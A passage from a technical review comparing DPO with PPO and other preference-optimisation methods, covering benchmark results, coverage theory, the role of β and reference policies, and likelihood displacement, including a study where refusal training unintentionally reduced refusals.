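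They then compared the methods on Anthropic's dialogue data, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58% of the time. A year earlier, human judges comparing Reddit summaries had preferred DPO's by the same share.

Xu and colleagues also tried an iterative form of DPO. In each round the policy writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. A separate reward model, used only for evaluation, gave the SFT model an average score of 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO therefore closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO, but it brought back the need for a reward model during training.

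On a safety dataset, DPO had trouble producing a model that was both safe and helpful. Its results depended on which preference pairs Xu and colleagues kept for training, as the table shows. Both methods started from the same model. A helpfulness score of zero means the trained model was as helpful as a model released with the dataset.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.47 | 99.6% |
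| DPO, all pairs | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| DPO, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| DPO, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | 95.8% |

The largest differences were on programming, where tests show whether an answer is correct. On APPS, iterative DPO solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, less than SFT and ten percentage points less than PPO. On the hardest APPS problems, PPO solved 9.1%, SFT 3.9% and iterative DPO 3.7%. On CodeContests, a harder set, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, SFT 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. Much of the DPO model's code was meaningless. PPO's advantage depended on model size. With 7 billion parameters, it solved slightly fewer introductory APPS problems than SFT.

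The two methods also used different training data in these experiments. PPO scored every program the model wrote by its test results, so there was no reward model whose errors could affect training. For CodeContests, DPO's pairs were correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. For APPS, iterative DPO used five of the model's own programs per problem, but when all five failed, the preferred sample was a solution from the dataset. DPO's poor results may therefore be due to the pairs as much as to the loss.

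### The same data for both methods

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* removes this difficulty by giving both methods the same labels. Both started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. On each of five preference datasets, the study trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, whose reward model was trained on the same pairs. Four of the datasets supplied 60,908 pairs each, and Chatbot Arena supplied 20,465. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks and PPO's lead over DPO in two of the skills. The SFT model's average score was 56.8.

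| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | PPO's lead in coding | PPO's lead in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 0.5 | 12.1 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 6.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset. Its average lead was only 0.7 points, but statistically significant. PPO did better in coding on all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points, and in reasoning by an average of 1.3. DPO was more truthful by 2.5 points. PPO also led in safety by an average of 2.3 points, almost entirely because of Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their choices made both policies less safe than the SFT model, especially the DPO policy.

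The choice of data mattered far more than that of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best results came from UltraFeedback, in which a language model rated several qualities of each answer separately.

PPO has two further options that DPO lacks. One is to use a larger reward model, but replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised the UltraFeedback average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly through better results on school mathematics. The other is to learn from questions without labelled answers. With the larger reward model and questions from the mathematics benchmark's own training set, accuracy on that benchmark reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model.

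### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

PPO differs from DPO in both its algorithm and the outputs it learns from. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of the outputs by using the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training. IPO is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed difference between the two log ratios. The offline policies trained on pairs from a fixed dataset, while the online policies generated their own pairs during training and a preference model chose the better output in each. The preference model had been trained on the same dataset, so online training used no extra human judgements.

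A large model took the place of human judges, as in the earlier work by Gao and colleagues. The policies had 770 million parameters. On all four datasets, online training generally gave higher win rates than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher. The difference was clearest for summaries and helpful dialogue. A lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the offline policies' lower win rates, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for them but kept one configuration for the online policies.

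They tested several other explanations. In one experiment, they saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. On most of the datasets, it did little better than with the original pairs. Offline training on high-quality pairs, written by the finished online policy, improved only slightly on the SFT model. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

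The online policies wrote better answers, even though the offline policies were better at recognising good ones. Used as classifiers, the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies did no better than chance.

Including at least one output from the SFT model in each pair helped offline training most. At the start of training, the policy itself would produce such outputs. As training continues, the policy changes and the fixed pairs become less relevant to it, whereas online training keeps replacing them. The replacements need not be perfectly up to date, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm. Song (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explains the advantage of online methods through coverage, the degree to which the pairs include the outputs a policy might produce.

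Tang and colleagues used small models and a simulated judge, and they expected DPO to behave like IPO but did not show it. Their results still suggest that much of PPO's advantage comes from training on new outputs, which is also possible with a DPO-style loss. Xu and colleagues' programming results suggest, however, that a few rounds of new samples may not be enough.

### Which network falls short

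The theory of Shi and colleagues may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In this theory, RLHF does better when only the policy network is too limited, and DPO does better when only the reward network is. When both networks fall short in exactly the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO give equally good policies, and online DPO, in which the pairs come from the policy during training, can beat both. If only the policy network is too limited, however, new samples may not help DPO at all.

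They tested these predictions by comparing RLHF with online DPO on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was limited, while online DPO did better when the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was too.

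Shi and colleagues also explained why DPO can need more comparisons than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished text, but the policy that DPO trains chooses one token at a time, so it has to learn how each token affects the chance of a good result.

Suppose a two-word output earns a reward of 2 if the second word is "good" and 0 otherwise. A reward model's score only has to depend on the second word. Under the reference policy, "good" follows the first word A half of the time and the first word B a tenth of the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each first word by the average of exp(reward) over the second words that may follow it, then rescales. That average is 0.5 × e² + 0.5 = 4.19 for A and 0.1 × e² + 0.9 = 1.64 for B. The odds of A over B must therefore rise by a factor of 2.6, although the reward does not depend on the first word. A real vocabulary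 has tens of thousands of possible first tokens, and each needs its own adjustment.

A reward that depends on a few features can thus require a policy that depends on many, which causes the gap in the earlier example with 5 relevant features out of 1,000. In an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the number of pairs fell.

Shi and colleagues used their theory to attribute PPO's success on programming to its perfect reward, and its failure to match DPO on film reviews in 2023 to a weak reward model. The explanation for film reviews is incomplete, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that received the true scores. According to the theory, RLHF with a perfect reward should do at least as well as DPO, but only if optimisation is also perfect. The APPS results show that an ordinary PPO run can fall far short of that, so poor optimisation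 is the more likely reason for the 2023 result.

### DPO's place in current training

Developers can combine DPO with reinforcement learning, and several recent open models do. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A reward is verifiable when a program can check the answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, kept the same order for the next generation, which includes Olmo 3 Think, a model that reasons at length before answering.

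The preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think involved no human comparisons. The developers gave prompts to two models from another family, Qwen 3, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred and the smaller model's as dispreferred. The policy learns from the difference in quality, so the labels can be useful even if the smaller model is sometimes right.

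Neither answer comes from the policy, so these pairs lack the property that Tang and colleagues found most helpful. Ettinger and colleagues still found that the DPO stage improved the model beyond SFT, and reported that it prepares the model for reinforcement learning. They also found that DPO training worked well only if it stopped early.

The last stage uses a method based on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. GRPO uses this average in place of PPO's value function.

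About four-fifths of the roughly 105,000 prompts in this stage concerned mathematics, programming or precise instructions, and programs checked the answers. The rest were general chat, and a language model scored each answer between 0 and 1.

Ettinger and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, as other developers had done, and found that training remained stable. The final training stage of Olmo 3 therefore does not maximise the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO.

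Generating answers during training, which DPO avoids, still takes a lot of compute. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines generated answers while 8 updated the policy, and those 8 spent three-quarters of their time waiting.

Research from 2026 describes similar pipelines. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main methods of modern post-training, the training that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. The order varies, and *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares models that received DPO before GRPO with models that received it afterwards. Some developers skip DPO. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) describes the conventional recipe for reasoning models as SFT followed directly by reinforcement learning. It also cites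 a proof that GRPO with two answers per prompt is equivalent to online DPO, so the two families overlap.

In the Olmo models, DPO has replaced the combination of a reward model and PPO that InstructGPT used to learn from comparisons. The 2024 results make this a reasonable choice for general chat, where PPO's small advantage may not justify the extra effort and better data bring larger gains. DPO has not replaced reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can supply the reward instead of a reward model. Olmo 3's training also still uses learned scores, because a language model grades its chat answers much as a reward model would. These conclusions apply to openly documented models. Companies that keep their training methods private may use different ones.

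## What the loss assumes about the reference policy

DPO can train on pairs from any source, such as the Qwen answers used for Olmo 3. The argument that DPO gives the same result as RLHF, however, depends on three assumptions:

- The pairs come from the reference policy, or from a model much like it.
- The reference policy gives a reasonable probability to every output that matters, so that these outputs can turn up in the pairs.
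- β has a suitable value, which lets the policy move far enough to improve but not so far that its output falls apart.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DPO's ability to train on any preference pairs as an advantage, especially when another model wrote the outputs. It also notes that lowering the DPO loss is not theoretically guaranteed to raise the expected reward.

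### Outputs that appear in no pair

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset compares only A and B, and two thirds of the labels favour A. If β = 1 and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the expected loss is lowest when the trained policy makes A twice as probable as B. Many policies meet this condition, and the table shows two of them.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected loss | KL divergence from the reference policy |
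|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| P | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.637 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.637 | 1.81 |

P and Q have the same DPO loss, but Q nearly always produces C, which nobody has rated. In RLHF, the KL penalty would subtract 1.81 points from Q's reward and only 0.05 from P's. The reward model would also have to score C. That score might be wrong, but Q would be the best policy only if C's score were 4.2 points higher than A's.

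Training that starts from the reference policy does not have to end at Q. If the policy stored a separate score for each response, every step would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, and training would end with probabilities of about 0.603, 0.302 and 0.095 for A, B and C. This result is close to P only because of where training started, as the loss does not favour P. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that a good response missing from the pairs receives no signal that would make it more probable.

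In a real network, the probabilities of different responses depend on shared parameters, so training on some responses also changes the probabilities of others. Song and colleagues illustrated this with three responses that start out equally probable and whose scores depend on two shared parameters. The middle response has half of each feature that distinguishes the other two. If the data favour the middle response over the first, training raises the third response's score above both. By the time the middle response is 2.7 times as probable as the first, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The pairs contain no information about whether the third response is the best or the worst, so they can't show whether this result is good or bad.

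DPO can lower the average reward even when every response appears in the data, if some comparisons are far more common than others. Gopalan and colleagues showed this in a variant of their one-parameter policy example with three kinds of pair. The average reward fell when 50 of the 60 pairs were of one kind, but rose when there were ten pairs of each.

### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues measured coverage by dividing an output's probability under a trained policy by its probability under the reference policy, and taking the largest such ratio over all outputs. *Global coverage* means that this maximum stays below some fixed number for every policy that training might produce. *Local coverage* requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

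Global coverage is a demanding condition. If the policy could be any distribution, it could put all its probability on the output the reference policy is least likely to produce. The bound would then have to be at least as large as the number of possible outputs. A real network cannot represent every distribution, so the bound may be smaller in practice.

Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee good performance, while RLHF needs only local coverage. Their proof assumes both methods learn rewards that are accurate on average for outputs from the reference policy. For each method, the possible shortfall from the best policy is proportional to the coverage bound times the reward's root mean squared error. The local bound is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

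The proof that DPO can fail uses a reference policy that produces only two of three responses. Suppose each of the two has a probability of 0.5 and a true reward of 0, and DPO's implicit reward for each is −0.1. The error is small, and the margin between the two responses is exactly right. With β = 0.1, however, an implicit reward of −0.1 means a response's probability has fallen by a factor of e (about 2.7). The two responses now have 37% of the probability between them, and the third has the other 63%. Because the reference policy never produces the third response, the KL divergence is infinite.

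RLHF avoids this outcome as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. If they lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the resulting policy is at most 2R/β. RLHF also measures the divergence on outputs that the policy itself generates, so a policy that often produced the third response would incur the penalty.

The infinite value is an idealisation, because a language model gives every text at least a tiny probability. If the reference probability of the third response were 10⁻²⁰, the KL divergence would be about 28, a penalty of 2.8 points of reward at β = 0.1. The proof also shows only that a bad policy can satisfy the accuracy condition, not that training will find it.

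Offline training does not always require global coverage. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) replaced log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z is the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. This adds a second penalty, the χ² divergence, which rises much faster than the KL divergence when an output becomes far more probable than it was under the reference policy. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can make an output up to about 22,000 times as probable. With both penalties, the limit is about 11 times.

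The new method, χPO, is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the reference policy covers well, even if it covers other policies poorly. The weakness that Song and colleagues found therefore comes partly from the KL penalty, not only from the fixed data. The guarantee holds only if the pairs come from the reference policy and the implicit rewards stay within a fixed range. Changing the loss also cannot supply information about outputs that the reference policy never produces.

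New samples help because coverage improves during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified form of DPO in which each new policy generates the next batch of pairs. As the policy approaches the optimum, its outputs become more useful for finding it. To reach an error of ε, this method needs a number of pairs proportional to coverage × log(1/ε), while any method limited to pairs from the original policy needs a number proportional to coverage / ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is about 5 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

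This helps to explain why online policies did better in the experiments by Tang and colleagues. The analysis assumes a simple class of policies, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and batches that are large enough given how well the initial policy covers the optimum. If that coverage is poor, the first batch still has to be very large.

### A KL penalty on new outputs

Song and colleagues proposed Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds the missing KL penalty back to DPO. At each step, the policy trains on labelled pairs from the fixed dataset and also generates new outputs. HyPO estimates the KL divergence from the log ratio between the policy and the reference policy on these outputs, and gives the penalty its own weight, λ. The new outputs need no labels, so the method requires neither a reward model nor a value function.

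In the example with A, B and C, this penalty would distinguish policies P and Q, which have KL divergences of 0.05 and 1.81. The penalty would start to apply as soon as the policy produced C much more often than the reference policy does.

On Reddit summaries, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 45 to 27 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 69 to 49 for one with 2.8 billion. GPT-4 preferred the smaller model's summaries 46% of the time, compared with 42% for DPO, but results varied by about 2.5 points between runs. The larger model's win rate rose more clearly, from 44% to 51%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO still had a higher win rate.

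They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct for general chat. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, the original model scored 8.10, DPO lowered this to 7.75, and HyPO scored 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, the length-adjusted scores were 26.0 for the original model, 28.4 for DPO and 30.7 for HyPO. However, HyPO loses one of DPO's main advantages because the policy has to generate text during training.

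### How much β matters

A small β can turn a slight tendency in the data into a rule. If the preferred and dispreferred outputs come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l, Pan and colleagues showed that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β).

Suppose that 60% of preferred answers contain a bulleted list, compared with 50% of dispreferred answers and 50% of the reference policy's answers. The policy that minimises the loss uses a list 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Training normally stops well short of this optimum, so the size of the effect also depends on how long training runs.

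Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β for two models with 7 billion parameters, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B. They trained both on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows the models' length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores and the share of held-out pairs that the Mistral model ranked correctly, measured in two ways.

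| β | Mistral-7B score | Tulu-2-7B score | Correct by implicit reward (Mistral) | Correct by probability (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 72% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 74% | 51% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 75% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 75% | 61% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate | 77% | 70% |

Both models did best with a β well below the usual 0.1, but their performance fell sharply when β was slightly lower than its best value. At 0.01, Tulu-2-7B scored lower than before training, and at 0.005 its output degenerated. The benchmark has only about 800 questions, which suggests a sampling error of about a point in each score. The difference between 0.02 and 0.01 for Mistral is therefore too small to matter, but the drop at 0.005 is harder to attribute to sampling error.

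Liu and colleagues traced part of this sensitivity to individual tokens. The KL penalty applies to whole outputs, so it can permit extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens. A smaller β made such changes more common. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-answer token lost the most probability, which made answers longer. At β = 0.01, the Mistral model's answers were about 75% longer than before DPO.

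These experiments show that a comparison between DPO and another method can depend on whether anyone tuned β. They used one preference dataset and an AI judge, so they do not establish a best value of β for other tasks.

### Ranking by reward and ranking by probability

The last two columns of the table differ because a pair can have a positive margin even when the preferred output is less probable than the other. At β = 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit reward ranked 72% of pairs correctly, but the preferred output was more probable in only half of all pairs.

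Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found the same gap earlier in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. When the validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had originally ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the difference in pairs it already ranked correctly.

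They also calculated how low the loss must fall before a wrongly ranked pair changes order. The threshold is −log σ(βc), where c is the log of the dispreferred output's reference probability divided by the preferred output's. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693 and must fall to 0.313 for c = 10, but to 0.007 for c = 50. Long texts can easily reach c = 50, since 50 extra tokens in the preferred output with an average probability of 0.37 are enough.

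Preferred answers are often longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities, so ranking by total probability makes the models look worse than they may be. On another dataset, two public DPO models ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total probability, but 53% and 54% when Chen and colleagues divided the log-probabilities by length. Both models were still far from the roughly 99% by total probability that perfect optimisation of the DPO objective would typically have given.

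Higher ranking accuracy is not always better, though. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but win rate later fell while accuracy kept rising. The table shows a similar pattern for Mistral-7B, which ranked the most pairs correctly by probability at β = 0.005 but scored lower there than at any larger β.

### Pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly

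Yang and colleagues had described how DPO's gradient weight can shrink while the policy still ranks a pair wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, called this *premature satisfaction* and proposed a small change to the loss. Their method, Hybrid-DPO, uses no new outputs and no additional KL penalty. It is also abbreviated to HyPO, but is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method of the same name.

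Let Δ be the log-probability of the preferred output minus that of the dispreferred output under the policy, and let Δ_ref be the same difference under the reference policy. The DPO loss is −log σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref)). Hybrid-DPO replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative:

L = −log σ(β(Δ − max{0, Δ_ref}))

For example, suppose that β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ = −1. The dispreferred output is still 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one, but DPO's weight on the pair has already fallen to 0.12. With the clipped value, the weight is 0.73, so the pair still has a large effect on the update. The two losses are identical for pairs that the reference policy ranks correctly.

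A better reference policy reduces the number of wrongly ranked pairs but doesn't eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs had a negative Δ_ref even when the reference was a version of Llama 3 8B that had already gone through preference training.

In a direct comparison with the same starting model and settings, Hybrid-DPO's answers beat DPO's 56% of the time, and the share of pairs in which the model gave the preferred answer the higher probability rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. Training took about as long as with DPO. Yuan and colleagues reported an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO across the main benchmarks, but that version also used a stronger reference policy and required a larger difference between the two outputs. On AlpacaEval 2, the full method led DPO by an average of 8.9 points for the two Llama models. With clipping alone, the lead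 was 4.7 points.

The clipped loss no longer corresponds to RLHF with a fixed reference policy, because the reference value it uses for a pair depends on which output the labeller chose. Suppose the reference policy gives A a log-probability 3 lower than B's, and labellers are evenly divided between them. DPO would leave the difference at −3, since there is no preference to learn, while Hybrid-DPO would move it to −1.5. Clipping helps when the label is right and the reference policy is wrong, but it also gives mistaken labels more influence, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

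### Stronger and mismatched reference policies

The reference policy need not be the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as the reference. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 20.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 34.4. For each combination, the table gives the best score across several values of β.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Own starting model as reference | Mistral v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
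|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference policy helped only when it was related to the model in training. Mistral-7B and Mistral v0.2 share a base model, while Tulu-2-7B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. With Mistral v0.2 as its reference policy, Tulu-2-7B scored lower than it had originally, and its output degenerated at every β of 0.1 or less. Using Llama 3 as the reference policy still produced a small gain, even though Llama 3 divides text into tokens differently from Llama 2.

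With the related references, the best β was 1.0, about a hundred times the best value for Mistral-7B with its own starting model. A large β keeps the optimal policy close to the reference policy, so part of the gain may come from imitating a better model. The trained Mistral-7B came very close to its reference policy's score of 20.6 but did not exceed it. Four combinations are too few to determine what makes two models compatible, and Tulu's gain of 0.7 points could be chance.

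### Training without a reference policy

These difficulties are one reason to drop the reference policy. The simplest version replaces each log ratio with the log-probability under the policy alone, so the loss becomes −log σ(β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x)). Training then directly optimises the probabilities the model will use to generate text, and a reference policy that ranks a pair wrongly can no longer weaken the training signal.

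Liu and colleagues proved that this loss corresponds to maximising the reward plus β times the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. This is equivalent to maximising the reward with a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution over all texts. Removing the reference policy therefore has the same effect as using one that gives a fluent answer and a random string of tokens the same probability. The loss no longer helps the policy keep the language ability it had before preference training.

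In one test with Mistral-7B, the simple reference-free loss scored 12.8 at its best β, compared with 16.3 for DPO, and its answers were about twice as long. Chen and colleagues varied the reference policy's influence by multiplying the reference term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when that influence was stronger.

Successful reference-free methods replace the reference policy with another constraint. ORPO adds a supervised loss on the preferred output, and SimPO divides log-probabilities by length and sets a target for the difference. ORPO scored 14.7 in a setting comparable to that of Liu and colleagues. This is higher than the 13.4 of the earlier Zephyr model, which was trained with DPO at β = 0.1, but lower than the 16.3 that DPO reached at β = 0.01. ORPO's apparent advantage was therefore partly due to poorly tuned DPO.

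The SimPO results are stronger evidence that good chat performance does not require a separate reference policy, provided that something else limits how far the policy moves. Yuan and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on two Mistral and two Llama models, choosing DPO's β from 0.01 and 0.1. SimPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score was 3 to 6 points higher on all four. Hybrid-DPO scored higher still, but its reference policy was a model trained with SimPO.

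When the pairs are fixed, developers can store the reference policy's log-probabilities, so saving computing resources is a weak reason to drop it. But keeping it in the DPO loss gives less protection than the KL penalty in RLHF, because the loss uses its probabilities only for outputs in the pairs.

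## Why preferred outputs can lose probability, and the losses designed to prevent it

DPO is meant to make preferred outputs more likely, but their probability often falls during training, along with that of the dispreferred outputs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They say it occurs when training lowers the loss but leaves the preferred samples with a lower average log-probability than at the start.

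### Equal margins from different probabilities

The loss for a pair depends only on the margin, and adding the same number to the log-probabilities of both samples doesn't change the margin. The table gives an example with β = 0.1.

| | Log-probability of preferred sample | Log-probability of dispreferred sample | Difference between log ratios | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −41 | 0 | 0.693 |
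| Samples move apart | −36 | −44 | 7 | 0.403 |
| Both samples fall | −43 | −51 | 7 | 0.403 |

In the last row, the preferred sample is 20 times less probable than before training, but the loss is as low as in the row above.

The gradients determine whether the preferred sample loses probability as the margin grows. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred samples' log-probabilities. A small training step on one pair changes the preferred sample's log-probability in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l, and the margin in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖². The second quantity is never negative, so the margin grows. The preferred sample's log-probability falls whenever g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖², because the part of the step that lowers the dispreferred sample then also lowers the preferred one by more than the other part raises it.

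Measuring the margin in log-probabilities adds to the problem. *AlphaPO* (2025) notes that raising a probability from 0.10 to 0.15 adds about 0.40 to its logarithm, while raising it from 0.60 to 0.65 adds only 0.08. The same difference in probability therefore gives a larger margin when both outputs are improbable. A theoretical analysis, *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024), concluded that the loss lowers the probability of dispreferred outputs faster than it raises that of preferred ones, but did not test this experimentally.

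In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues (2024) attributed the fall in the preferred output's probability to pairs that are nearly identical, such as two solutions to an arithmetic problem that differ in one digit. The tokens before that digit have the same probability in both solutions, so they cancel out of the loss. The tokens after it are the same but appear in slightly different contexts, so training raises their probability in one context and lowers it in the other, and the two updates interfere.

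Razin and colleagues tested this explanation by training on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different degrees of textual similarity. Similarity did not predict the fall in probability, and the preferred samples became more probable in almost all groups. But pairs that differ by a single token are probably rare in that dataset, so the result doesn't rule out Pal and colleagues' explanation for data such as corrected arithmetic.

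### Where the lost probability goes

When some outputs become less probable, others must become more probable. These may appear in no training pair, like response C in the earlier example. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the outputs that gain are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They found both kinds in a very simple task, in which a model read a statement and answered in one token whether it agreed. After SFT, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. They recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, and averaged it over ten prompts. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were other spellings of the same word. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability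 of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

A preferred output can lose probability because of how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next token as another, and a token's score is the dot product of the two. Suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the direction of their difference, (−1, −1). If the text vector moves by exactly that amount, the score of "No" falls by 1, the score of "Never" falls by 3 and the score of "Yes" rises by 1.

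| Token | Starting probability | After one such move | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never" throughout, as the loss requires. But the first number in each vector represents disagreement, so moving away from "Never" also means moving away from disagreement in general. Real training also changes the token vectors and the rest of the network.

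For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the model's internal vectors over each output, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred output's sum. This is the gradient condition above with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred output's probability. In the UltraFeedback experiment, groups of pairs with higher CHES scores always showed a larger fall, while the lowest-scoring groups showed a rise.

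### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Displacement can undo the behaviour the pairs were meant to teach. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model identified the refusals. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

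DPO reduced the share of training requests that Gemma refused from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that Llama refused from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals of new requests fell similarly. Both models refused most requests before training, so both answers in the pair were refusals for more than 70% of requests. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered that of the other, and the probability shifted to answers that complied.

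Razin and colleagues prevented this by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but the problem returned when they kept more. Adding a supervised term to the loss also stopped the fall, though it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

### When a fall is harmless or useful

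A fall in a preferred output's probability is a poor measure of harm by itself. The preferred sample in the first table starts with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the model would almost never have produced that exact text anyway. Harm depends on how the probability of similar texts changes. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in general chat training, since DPO has improved many chat models.

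Song and colleagues argue that preferred responses sometimes need to lose probability. If the best response to a prompt is missing from the preference pairs, raising its probability means lowering that of other responses, which may include the preferred ones. They simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers that determined its reward, and used 10,000 comparisons among the first 50, which did not include the best response. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses and raised that of the best one.

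This worked because the responses shared features, so comparisons between some of them gave information about the rest. In a second simulation, each of 500 responses had a separate score and an unrelated reward, and the pairs covered only half of the responses. DPO still raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about them.

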